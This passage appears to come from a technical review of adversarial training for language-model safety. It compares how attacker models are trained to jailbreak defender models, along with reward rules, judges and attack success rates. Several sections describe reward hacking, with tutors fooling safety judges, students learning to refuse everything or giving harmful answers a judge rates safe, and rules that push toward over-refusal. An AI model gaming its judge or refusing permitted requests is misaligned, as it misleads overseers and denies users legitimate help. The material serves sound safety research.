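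A full run for a student of about 7 billion parameters takes 48 GPU-hours on H800 processors, plus the GPT-4 scoring. At the limit of 50 points, the search for one request takes 300 rewrites, 300 answers and 300 scores, plus extra calls to both models to estimate the priors. The Llama self-play run of Liu and colleagues works out at about 11 GPU-hours on H200 processors, though the two processors are not equivalent. Most of the improvement from search came in the first two rounds, so a team could stop there and use half the compute. Search also reintroduces the delay of the older alternating schemes.

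### Single messages or conversations

The tutor also needs preparation for the kind of attack the student will face. Even without attack training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded against GPT-4.1 nearly twice as often over several turns as with one message. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained tutors for both formats but co-trained their published students on single messages only. MACE's rewrites are also single messages, even when the search takes several steps to find them.

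Guo and colleagues built their method, MTSA, for conversations. They wrote a few examples of each attack strategy and used a model to generate 400 conversations from them. Each of the attacker's messages follows a written thought that assesses the conversation so far and plans the next move. Removing these thoughts from the training data made the tutor's attacks much less effective. Fine-tuning on the 100 least similar conversations gave a better balance of attack strength and variety after a round of training than using all 400.

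When the student is trained on conversations, it is hard to tell which reply caused a harmful answer, because a reply can look harmless and still lead to one two turns later. MTSA takes two alternative replies at the same point and runs the conversation to its end from each. A reward model scores both endings for safety and helpfulness, and the update adjusts the relative probability of the two replies to match the difference between the scores. This raised the total token count by about 20% over training on the last turn alone. AdvGRPO trains its tutors on conversations without playing out alternative endings. It combines each turn's own score with a second score, at half the weight, for how well the attacker's messages escalate as a series, so a message that only sets up later ones can still be rewarded.

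After three rounds, the final tutor's success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5% against the Zephyr-7B student and from 50.5% to 24.0% against Llama-2-7B. The Zephyr student also became more resistant to two conversational attack methods it had not trained on. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and RedQueen's from 57.5% to 19.5%. Unsafe answers to single messages in the BeaverTails benchmark also fell, from 24.5% to 11.5%.

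Protection seems to carry over less well from single messages to conversations. Wen and colleagues gave their tutor no supervised examples of conversations and used a changed system prompt to produce multi-turn attacks. They tested the student with X-Teaming, which plans attacks across several turns, using ten strategies for each harmful request. At least one of the ten succeeded for 85.4% of requests, compared with 94.9% before training. The success rate per strategy fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. The comparison with MTSA is loose because X-Teaming is a harder test than those used on MTSA, and the students and judges differ. Still, a team that expects conversational attacks has good reason to include them in training.

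MTSA's tutor obtained its most harmful answers at the third turn, and by the eighth turn the answers were less harmful than at the first. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the tutor's strategies, which aim to succeed within the first few turns. They trained the tutor on conversations of at most five turns, so a student that resists it may not have faced an attacker who is willing to take longer.

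## Setting the rewards and the judge

The student learns only what the rewards reinforce, however good the tutor is. Mistakes in the reward rule or the judge's verdicts can train either model to do something nobody intended.

### Rewards for harm, refusal, format and faithfulness

Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, has a rule simple enough to check by hand. A 7-billion-parameter classifier called WildGuard answers three yes-or-no questions about each exchange: whether the tutor's prompt is harmful, whether the student's answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The rule combines four rewards:

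- **Harm.** The student gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses it for a harmful one. The tutor gets the opposite.
- **Refusal.** The student gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it otherwise. The tutor again gets the opposite.
- **Format.** Each side gains for separating its private reasoning from its answer in the required layout, and loses for failing to.
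- **Faithfulness.** The tutor gains if its rewrite has the same label as the seed, harmful or harmless, and loses if the label has changed.

The size of each reward is adjustable. Suppose harm and refusal are each worth 1, and the student always gets the format right, so that the format reward can be ignored. The student's scores are then:

| Student's answer | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
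| Refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Harmless answer that does not refuse | 0 | +2 |
| Harmful answer that does not refuse | −2 | 0 |

On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a student that refuses everything averages 1. A student that complies with every request averages 0, because it scores −2 on the harmful prompts and +2 on the harmless ones. A student that refuses the harmful prompts and helps with the harmless ones averages 2.

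The even mix matters because if 90% of the prompts were harmful, the student would earn an average reward of 1.8 by refusing everything, and would gain very little by learning to tell the prompts apart.

The rule also discourages safe partial answers. Suppose someone asks how to make a dangerous drug, and the student explains the drug's health risks instead. If WildGuard doesn't count this as a refusal, the answer scores 0, while a flat refusal scores 2. Training will therefore favor the flat refusal, even though one aim of safety training is to offer safe, related information.

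Making the refusal reward smaller helps only partly. With a reward of 0.25, a flat refusal of a harmful prompt scores 1.25 and a safe partial answer scores 0.75, which is a much narrower gap. But refusing everything averages 1, against 1.25 for correct behavior, so the incentive to avoid over-refusal is also weaker. A better solution is to keep the refusal reward for harmless prompts and drop it for harmful ones. Any safe answer to a harmful prompt then scores the same, much as it does under the rule of Bullwinkel and colleagues.

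Self-RedTeam bases the refusal reward on the label of the rewritten prompt, whereas Wen and colleagues base theirs on the seed. If the tutor rewrites a harmful seed into a harmless question, Self-RedTeam rewards the student for answering it. This avoids teaching the student to refuse harmless messages, but the reward then depends on WildGuard detecting harmful prompts.

If an attack is disguised well enough that WildGuard labels a harmful prompt harmless, the student scores 0 whether it refuses or gives a harmful answer, so the reward doesn't favor refusing. The tutor's rewards discourage such attacks. With faithfulness also worth 1, a successful attack on a harmful seed earns the tutor 3 if WildGuard labels the prompt harmful and −1 if it doesn't. The tutor's instructions also tell it that the classifier should still detect the harm. Training therefore steers the tutor away from disguises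 that WildGuard misses, although a real attacker would have no reason to avoid them.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues uses a simpler reward, r, which is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. A plain refusal scores 0. The tutor tries to make the average reward as low as possible and the student tries to make it as high as possible:

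min over tutors, max over students: average of r(prompt, answer)

By the theorem, r is at least 0 for every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, so the student is safe on all of them. In outline, if some prompt drew an unsafe answer, a tutor could bring the average reward down to −1 by always sending that prompt. The equilibrium average would then have to be −1, but the student could raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two sides would not be at an equilibrium.

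This proof treats the student as giving one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models sample their answers. If half the answers to a prompt scored −1 and half scored +1, the average would be 0, and the tutor might gain nothing by sending that prompt. If the theorem is read as a statement about average scores, it could allow up to half the answers to a prompt to be unsafe.

The rewards Self-RedTeam actually uses lead to a stronger result than the paper states. With the values in the table, every prompt has some answer that scores 2, the maximum. A student that always gave such an answer would average 2 against any tutor, so the equilibrium average must also be 2. If any prompt averaged less, the tutor would switch to it. Every sampled answer to every prompt must therefore score 2. This argument holds even if refusals don't score 0, and it closes the gap left by sampling. It also shows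 that the ideal student under these rewards refuses every prompt labelled harmful and never gives a safe partial answer.

Both versions still assume that the judge is right and that training reaches an equilibrium. According to the paper's Appendix B.1, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

The assumption that the tutor can send any prompt is further from practice, because a real tutor sends only the prompts it has learned to write. During training, the share of harmless answers settled near 100%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the student was approaching the safe region the theorem predicts. But WildJailbreak attacks succeeded between 21% and 54% of the time against the five finished students, which had learned to resist their own tutors but not the many attacks those tutors had missed.

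Sharing weights between the student and the tutor can restrict the tutor further, because the student's tendency to refuse can carry over when the model acts as tutor. In the second half of training, the ordinary Llama 3.1 model refused 25.3% of its rewriting tasks as tutor. The Llama model whose refusals had been removed beforehand refused 7.2%, and the Qwen models refused at most 0.11%.

The format and faithfulness rewards also break the theorem's assumption of a zero-sum game, because one side can gain them without the other losing anything. Appendix B.1 therefore treats the two rewards as constraints on which models may play. Both models must follow the format, the tutor must still be able to write harmless prompts, and the student must not refuse harmless requests. According to the appendix, the payoff is still zero-sum within those limits and the theorem applies unchanged.

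The original proof doesn't quite carry over, because it relies on a tutor that sends only one prompt and a student that refuses everything, and these constraints rule out both. A simple fix is to have the student refuse only harmful prompts and the tutor repeat its one successful attack only when the seed is harmful.

A harder problem is that training can't enforce the constraints exactly, so it penalizes violations instead. According to Appendix B.1, the penalized game matches the constrained one as the penalty grows without limit, and comes close to it when the penalty is large enough. Whether the penalties used in training are large enough is an empirical question. The appendix also leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original model and the supervised examples of ordinary conversation, both of which affect the result.

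### Separate goals for the two sides

Paulus and colleagues argue that the tutor's and student's goals are not exact opposites. If the tutor's reward is the negative of the student's, the tutor can win by making the student produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. This may be easier than getting the student to misjudge a request, and it teaches the student little about misuse.

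The objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. WildGuard would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. Gibberish in response to a harmful prompt would then score 0 for both sides, which is better for the tutor than a refusal but worse than a harmful answer. In response to a harmless prompt, it would earn the student the full 2 points. The bigger weakness is that the rule doesn't measure answer quality. This may partly explain why Self-RedTeam's students became much worse at ordinary conversation until Liu and colleagues added supervised examples.

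AdvGame (Paulus et al.) gives the student and the tutor their own goals, and its judge compares two candidates instead of scoring them. If the seed is harmful, the judge prefers the student answer that deflects more skilfully with safe, related information, and the tutor attack that drew the more compliant answer. If the seed is harmless, the student should comply and the tutor tries to make it deflect. Gibberish neither complies nor deflects, so the tutor has no particular reason to cause it. A safe partial answer can also beat a flat refusal, which Self-RedTeam's rule doesn't allow.

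The judge first checks whether each rewrite is faithful to its seed. An unfaithful rewrite always loses to a faithful one, and if both are unfaithful, the winner is random. The student's preference is also random for any answer to an unfaithful rewrite.

The judge compares attacks using the better of the student's two answers to each. An attack therefore can't win just because the student gave one bad answer, which makes the tutor's signal less noisy than in the method of Wen and colleagues.

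Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons because numerical scores are hard to calibrate. An answer's harmfulness has no true numerical value, and a language model might score two nearly identical answers 6 and 7 when it sees them separately. In a comparison, the judge only has to rank the two answers correctly. Comparisons also suit the preference-based updates that AdvGame uses instead of GRPO.

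The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for the original models and for students trained with each method. GPT-4o judged the results on the three fixed benchmarks. PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt their attacks to the model being tested. TAP explores several branches of rewrites, and GCG uses the model's gradients to find usually unreadable strings of text.

| Student | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
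|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 |

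AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam is largest against PAIR and TAP, whose attacks are readable text like those AdvGame's tutor writes. The two methods are about equal against GCG. The Llama student trained with AdvGame did worse on DAN than the one trained with Self-RedTeam, and refused many more harmless requests than the original model. AdvGame preserved general ability well. On Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult user requests, the Qwen student's score rose from 55.5 to 61.3 with AdvGame and fell to 52.2 with Self-RedTeam.

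AdvGame had more resources available in this comparison. Its judge had 32 billion parameters for the Qwen student, while WildGuard has 7 billion. Each AdvGame run could use up to 768 GPU-hours (16 H200 GPUs for 48 hours), while Self-RedTeam's Llama run with supervised data used about 14. Paulus and colleagues also used a sample of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks for validation, so that benchmark was not a completely unseen test for AdvGame.

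AdvGame's ablations are more informative about the judge because they change one part of the method at a time. The last row is a separate version that uses GRPO with numerical scores. All results are attack success rates, in per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Tutor learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
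| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| GRPO with numerical scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

Switching from comparisons to separate scores did more damage than stopping the tutor from improving. The learning curves show higher validation rewards with separate scores, but they aren't comparable because each run used its own kind of judge to calculate those rewards. Paulus and colleagues think separate scores made it easier for the models to exploit the judge. They don't claim that comparisons are always better, and they accept that a better reward model might solve part of the problem.

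None of these ablations restores the zero-sum goal while leaving the rest of AdvGame unchanged, so the value of separate goals is uncertain. The closest test is the GRPO version, which has separate models with separate goals but, like Self-RedTeam, doesn't use comparisons. Its attack success rates were only slightly lower than Self-RedTeam's on HarmBench (14.9% against 16.8%) and DAN (31.7% against 36.3%), but much lower on WildJailbreak (22.3% against 41.1%). On HarmBench and DAN, most of AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come from training on comparisons rather than from separate goals.

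### How the tutor exploits the judge

A tutor can raise its reward by abandoning the request it was supposed to rewrite. Self-RedTeam's faithfulness reward is meant to prevent this, but the other rewards can outweigh it.

Suppose the tutor gains 1 point for a faithful rewrite and loses 1 for an unfaithful one, the seed is harmless, and the student reliably helps with harmless requests. If the tutor rewrites the seed faithfully, it loses 2 points because the student answers correctly, and gains 1 for faithfulness, for a total of −1. If it instead turns the seed into a harmful request, it gets 2 − 1 = 1 when the student complies and −2 − 1 = −3 when the student refuses. The unfaithful rewrite therefore gets a higher average reward whenever the student complies more than half the time.

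A frozen student never learns to resist, so a tutor trained against it can keep its success rate above that level. This may explain why Liu and colleagues saw faithfulness drop markedly, with a figure of about 60%, when they trained a tutor against a frozen student. In self-play, the student improves, so this kind of drift earns the tutor less reward.

Self-RedTeam's check also compares only the labels of the seed and the rewrite, not their subjects, so a tutor can change a request about one crime into a request about another and still receive the full faithfulness reward. The tutor trained against a fixed student seems to have done something like this, repeatedly turning seeds on different subjects into requests for disinformation campaigns.

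The tutor can also exploit errors in the judge directly. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoSafety, a method that trains a 7-billion-parameter tutor and uses Qwen3Guard to score the answers the tutor obtains as safe (0), controversial (½) or unsafe (1). When this score was the tutor's only reward, it kept rising while the attacks drifted away from the original requests. For example, when the request was for a person's social security number, the tutor wrote a prompt that contained only rules for formatting the response, but still earned a high reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tutor had learned to exploit quirks of Qwen3Guard.

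Their solution is an intent gate:

tutor's reward = judge's score if similarity(rewrite, seed) > threshold, otherwise 0

For example, if the threshold is 0.6, a rewrite with a similarity of 0.4 scores 0 even if the judge rates the answer fully unsafe. With a faithfulness bonus instead of a gate, the reward for a successful attack can make up for the lost bonus. However, if every rewrite in a GRPO group fails the gate, they all score 0 and the tutor learns nothing from that group.

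Some earlier methods compare the seed with the student's answer instead. This checks more directly whether the attack obtained the content requested in the seed, but the student has to answer first. Checking the rewrite can avoid generating answers to bad prompts by rejecting them beforehand. EvoSafety's published pseudocode obtains the answer before it applies the gate, so it doesn't avoid this work.

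Zhang and colleagues say in the main text that their appendix proves the gate valid, but they make a weaker claim in the appendix itself. Their argument uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They assume that small changes to a prompt change the average embedding of the answer approximately linearly. The expected similarity between the answer and the seed is then approximately a linear function of the prompt's embedding. The similarity between the prompt and the seed is also a linear function of that embedding, but it can weight the same features differently, so one similarity can be high while the other is low. They therefore describe the gate as a proxy that takes little compute and whose reliability has to be measured.

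Similarity is also an imperfect measure of intent. A question about preventing a crime may be very similar to one about committing it, while a well-disguised request may use different words from the original. The gate can therefore accept a rewrite that has lost its harmful purpose and reject one that has kept it. AdvGame uses a language model to check faithfulness, which can assess meaning more directly, but the tutor could fool that model too.

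### How the student exploits the judge

The simplest exploit for the student is to refuse everything. Zhang and colleagues encountered this in EvoSafety even though it doesn't update the model it protects. Instead, it trains a separate 3-billion-parameter helper that reads each prompt and writes a short safety instruction to go before it. When they trained the helper only on harmful requests, it learned to write instructions to refuse, regardless of the prompt. In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly solved a school mathematics problem about children following an ice cream truck, but refused to answer when the helper's warning came before the problem.

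The remedy was to mix in mathematics problems and reward correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer earns:

0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − answer length ÷ maximum length)

A correct answer of half the maximum length therefore scores 0.9. Zhang and colleagues chose problems that a model already solved consistently, so that a wrong answer would probably be due to the helper. But most groups of answers would then have had identical scores, which give GRPO no training signal, so they rewarded shorter answers to break the ties. When all the answers in a group are correct, GRPO turns small differences in length into full-sized advantages, and the helper may learn more about keeping answers short than about keeping them correct.

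A student can also learn to write harmful answers that its judge rates as safe. This is harder to detect than refusing everything, because the safety scores look excellent. A second judge can help, but disagreement between the two doesn't by itself show that the student is exploiting one of them, since one judge may be stricter.

EvoSafety's trained tutor succeeded in 92.8% of attacks according to Qwen3Guard, the judge used in training, and 86.3% according to GPT-4.1. This gap of 6.5 points is no sign that the tutor exploited Qwen3Guard, which labels more answers unsafe in general. For ActorAttack, which EvoSafety did not train, the success rate was 75.4% according to Qwen3Guard and 40.9% according to GPT-4.1.

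A change in the gap between judges during training is better evidence of exploitation. Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o agreed about Wen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student before it trained on Qwen3Guard's scores. Afterward, GPT-4o flagged many more failures than Qwen3Guard did. The student also improved greatly by GPT-4o's scores, so exploitation could account for only part of the gain. A team can run the same test by having a second judge score the student before and after training.

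### Checking and repairing the judge

Liu and colleagues offer three checks on whether Self-RedTeam's gains depend on its training judge. First, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, then evaluated it with WildGuard. They report that it did better than the student trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 safety measures. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the student trained with WildGuard. If exploiting WildGuard had produced most of the gains, the student trained with WildGuard should have done better in this evaluation. The student trained with Qwen3Guard also did better than the untrained model on 10 of the 11 measures. The two classifiers could still share some blind spots.

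The second check uses attacks that adapt to the student, with judges that had no part in training. A HarmBench classifier based on Llama 2 judged PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks over many generations. GPT-4o judged X-Teaming. The table shows attack success rates (%) before and after training.

| Student | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
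| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Every rate fell, so the improvement is not just a product of WildGuard's judgments. But the results for X-Teaming are rather weak. The test covered only 50 harmful requests, so the 7-billion-parameter student's improvement from 88% to 80% amounts to four requests.

The third check is less independent than Liu and colleagues suggest. They say that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench use predefined labels instead of a guard model, and that Self-RedTeam improved on all of them. But those labels describe the prompts, and the paper's evaluation settings still use a classifier to judge from the first 512 tokens of each student answer whether it is a refusal or is harmful. The claim of improvement on every benchmark is also slightly wrong, because the ordinary Llama student's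 score for handling harmful requests on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

Paulus and colleagues, who were testing a competing method, re-evaluated the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student that Liu and colleagues had released, using GPT-4o as the judge. The gains on HarmBench and WildJailbreak held up, but the attack success rate on DAN was 36.3% both before and after training. Liu and colleagues had measured a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The two evaluations asked their judges somewhat different questions, so the choice of judge may not be the only cause of the discrepancy. Still, the improvement on DAN is much less certain than the improvements on the other two benchmarks.

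A second judge can reveal a problem, but the training judge will keep making the same mistake until someone corrects it. ARES therefore repairs the reward model before the student. A faulty reward model gives high scores to some unsafe answers, so if a team corrected only the student, further reinforcement learning against the same reward model could bring those answers back. A team using a live tutor could follow the same order by collecting the answers on which two judges disagree, having people label them, and correcting the training judge before continuing.

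## Updating the student

Teams disagree about which algorithm should update the student, and some add another kind of training because the student learns too little from the judge's scores alone.

### One cycle of AdvGRPO

AdvGRPO, the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, starts co-training with a prepared tutor and an ordinary student. They alternate, each training for 10 steps while the other is frozen. The tutor trains only on harmful requests. Half of each student batch is harmful requests that the frozen tutor rewrites as attacks, and the other half is unmodified harmless requests.

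Rollouts come in groups of eight. For each harmful request, the tutor writes eight separate attacks and the student answers each one once. Wen and colleagues instead have the student answer one attack several times. AdvGRPO's approach shows the student more attacks but makes the advantages noisier, because a weak attack alone can lift an answer above the group average.

GPT-4.1 rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the request, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The three ratings give an attack score:

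attack score = fit × (harm + detail) ÷ 200

The tutor tries to raise the attack score, and the student's reward is 1 minus that score. If an answer gets 8 for fit, 7 for harm and 6 for detail, the attack score is 0.52 and the student earns 0.48. A flat refusal gets 0 for fit, so it earns 1. A safe but detailed answer rated 3, 0 and 8 earns 0.88, so safe partial answers still earn slightly less than flat refusals. For a harmless request, the reward is fit × detail ÷ 100, and a refusal earns nothing.

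An answer that the judge can't follow might also get a low attack score. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore give the student zero if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the answer are non-Latin.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, for each token the student generates, is:

penalty = q − ln(q) − 1

Here q is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current student. If the two are equal, the penalty is 0. If training has made the token twice as likely, q is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19, and if it has made the token ten times as likely, the penalty is 1.40. The loss multiplies the penalty by 0.05 for the student and 0.1 for the tutor, so small changes add very little to the loss. AdvGRPO uses no extra memory for the starting model, because it can recover that model by switching off its add-on matrices.

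Each batch of rollouts is used for two updates. Clipping stops a token from contributing once its probability has moved more than 20% in the direction its advantage favors.

In a run with a 14-billion-parameter tutor, the tutor won easily at first, and then both sides' rewards fluctuated until they settled after about 500 steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the student checkpoint from when the attack score levels off. They argue that further training would only risk overfitting the student to the tutor's narrow range of attacks.

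### Normalizing each reward separately

The tutor in AdvGRPO has a second reward, a prompt score for attacks that are coherent, stay faithful to the request and follow the assigned strategy. It counts half as much as the attack score. If the two rewards are added together before the GRPO advantage is calculated, whichever varies more within the group will dominate.

AdvGRPO avoids this with Group reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalizes each reward before adding:

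z = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation, separately for each kind of reward

combined score = sum of (weight × z) over the kinds of reward

advantage = (combined score − batch mean) ÷ batch standard deviation

Suppose the student has become hard to attack, and a group of four attacks earns the scores below. The attack scores have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the prompt scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so every z value is +1 or −1. The clumsy attack that partly works has a combined score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If this group is the whole batch, the standard deviation of the combined scores is 1.118, which gives that attack an advantage of +0.45.

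| Attack | Attack score | Prompt score | Advantage from plain sum | Advantage from GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written, partly works | 0.1 | 0.8 | +1.26 | +1.34 |
| Clumsy, partly works | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.63 | +0.45 |
| Well written, fails | 0 | 0.8 | +0.63 | −0.45 |
| Clumsy, fails | 0 | 0.2 | −1.26 | −1.34 |

Training on the plain sum teaches the tutor to favor a polished attack that fails over a clumsy one that partly works. GDPO reverses this ranking, giving the order the weights were meant to produce.

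The student gains much less from GDPO directly. Each group of answers comes from either a harmful request or a harmless one, so the student's two rewards never occur in the same group. Normalizing each reward within its group is therefore the same as ordinary GRPO. GDPO differs only in the final normalization across the batch, which compensates for groups whose answers all score the same by enlarging the advantages in the other groups. If only one group in a batch of four has answers with different scores, the batch standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages in that group double. If GDPO makes the student much safer, it therefore probably does so by improving the tutor.

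Bullwinkel and colleagues tested GDPO and the 10-step turns by removing each one, in the same three-seed experiment that tested the tutor's preparation. One variant replaced GDPO with a weighted sum of the rewards, and the other swapped the learner after every step. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over the three seeds, of the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student.

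| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Without GDPO | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| Swapping every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |

The full method has the lowest average on three benchmarks and ties on WildGuardTest, but three runs are too few to establish the effect of removing GDPO or of swapping every step. Removing GDPO raised attack success on WildJailbreak by 8.6 points, with a standard error of about 9.2. The largest effect of swapping every step was 5.3 points on DAN, with a standard error of about 4.8.

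GDPO may improve consistency more than it improves the average. Without it, the spread between seeds on WildJailbreak was almost three times as wide. Even this is tentative, because with three runs of each version, a gap in spread at least this large would appear about one time in nine if both versions were equally consistent and their results normally distributed.

The turn length looks like a minor setting. One model was always frozen, even in the variant that swapped every step, so the experiment doesn't cover updating both models at the same time, as AdvGame does.

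### Normalizing by role in self-play

Self-play makes normalization harder because one model earns rewards as both tutor and student. Self-RedTeam compares each reward with the other rewards in the batch. If the batch mixes the two roles, the comparison partly reflects which role the model played.

For example, a student might face four attacks on harmful seeds, refuse three and give a safe partial answer to the other. Under Self-RedTeam's rule, with every reward worth 1 and the format reward left out, each refusal earns the student 2 and the tutor −1, while the partial answer earns the student 0 and the tutor 1.

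| Turn | Reward | Advantage, roles together | Advantage, roles separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student refuses (three turns) | +2 | +1.13 | +0.58 |
| Student gives partial answer (one turn) | 0 | −0.38 | −1.73 |
| Tutor's attack meets a refusal (three turns) | −1 | −1.13 | −0.58 |
| Tutor's attack draws the partial answer (one turn) | +1 | +0.38 | +1.73 |

When the two roles are normalized together, the student's four advantages add up to +3.0 and the tutor's to −3.0. Most of the update would make the model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote as student and less likely to repeat whatever it wrote as tutor. The tutor's one partial success would get less than a quarter of the weight it gets under separate normalization. When the roles are normalized separately, each role's advantages add up to zero, and the update compares attacks with other attacks and answers with other answers.

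Liu and colleagues found this separation critical. Methods with two models don't need it, since each model learns only from its own role. Self-play with ordinary GRPO wouldn't either, because all rollouts in a group would come from the same role.

### GRPO or preference updates

Paulus and colleagues tried GRPO in AdvGame and found it unstable: rewards swung widely during training, and the Qwen student's reward on validation prompts declined. With Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO produced a very safe student, with attack success rates of 1.5% on WildJailbreak and 0.3% on DAN. But that student answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training.

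They preferred an online version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from the judge's choice between two of the student's answers. The loss for each pair is:

loss = −ln σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

An answer's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current student to its probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and AdvGame sets β to 0.1. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

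At the start, both gains are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training later brings the preferred answer's gain to +10 and the rejected answer's to −10, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The strength of the push is proportional to 1 − σ, which falls from 0.5 to 0.12. DPO's push therefore weakens once the student has learned a preference. GRPO's doesn't weaken in this way, because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales small differences in reward back up to full size.

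DPO can also use answers that an older version of the student wrote, since the loss only requires two answers and a verdict. AdvGame takes advantage of this by sampling from a running average of the weights, with a decay rate of 0.95. That rate would normally mean keeping 95% of the old average at each step, but the printed formula reverses the proportions.

They tested both algorithms with both sources of rollouts. The table gives attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, in per cent.

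| Update | Rollouts from | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Averaged weights | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO | Current weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | Averaged weights | 33.6 | 55.6 | 63.7 |
| GRPO | Current weights | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

Generating rollouts with averaged weights made DPO much better and GRPO much worse. GRPO with averaged weights left the student more vulnerable on DAN than before training, when the attack success rate was 36.3%. When both algorithms used the current weights, GRPO did better than DPO on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. AdvGame's low attack success rates therefore depend on combining preference updates with rollouts from averaged weights, and replacing GRPO with DPO alone might not help. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the DPO runs used a judge that compares answers and the GRPO runs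 used one that scores them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that all their GRPO runs were stable, including those without GDPO, without the longer turns or without a prepared tutor. None of these components alone can therefore explain why AdvGRPO was stable, but other differences from AdvGame might. AdvGRPO leaves harmless requests unrewritten, trains only add-on matrices and uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, whereas AdvGame used an open model.

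The two teams also mean different things by stability. Bullwinkel and colleagues base their claim of stability on the student's helpfulness, which stayed high throughout training in every run. The student's safety was less predictable and varied between seeds. Paulus and colleagues looked at how much the rewards fluctuated, and they accept that GRPO might do better with more tuning and a better reward.

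### Comparing the three methods

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare AdvGRPO with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame on the same student, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They tested AdvGRPO themselves but took the figures for the other two methods from AdvGame's paper, which used a different judge. The untrained model's scores differ considerably between the two evaluations, so the table shows each method against its own baseline, giving the attack success rate in per cent before and after training.

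| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion tutor | 18.8 → 8.1 | 85.9 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 25.7 | 23.7 → 2.0 |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion tutor | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 23.7 → 1.7 |
| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 38.6 → 1.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | 31.6 → 16.8 | 69.6 → 41.1 | 36.3 → 36.3 | 38.6 → 22.0 |

AdvGame had the largest relative reduction in attack success on every benchmark. On WildJailbreak it cut successful attacks by 88%, compared with 63% for AdvGRPO with the smaller tutor and 75% with the larger one. AdvGRPO with the larger tutor matched AdvGame's final rate on HarmBench, but it started from a much lower baseline.

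The baselines may differ because of the prompts as well as the judge. AdvGame's figures for HarmBench and WildGuardTest cover only jailbreaks. The untrained model failed on 11.9% of the plain requests in HarmBench and 3.9% of those in WildGuardTest. AdvGRPO's baselines lie between the rates for plain requests and jailbreaks, as they would if its tests mixed the two.

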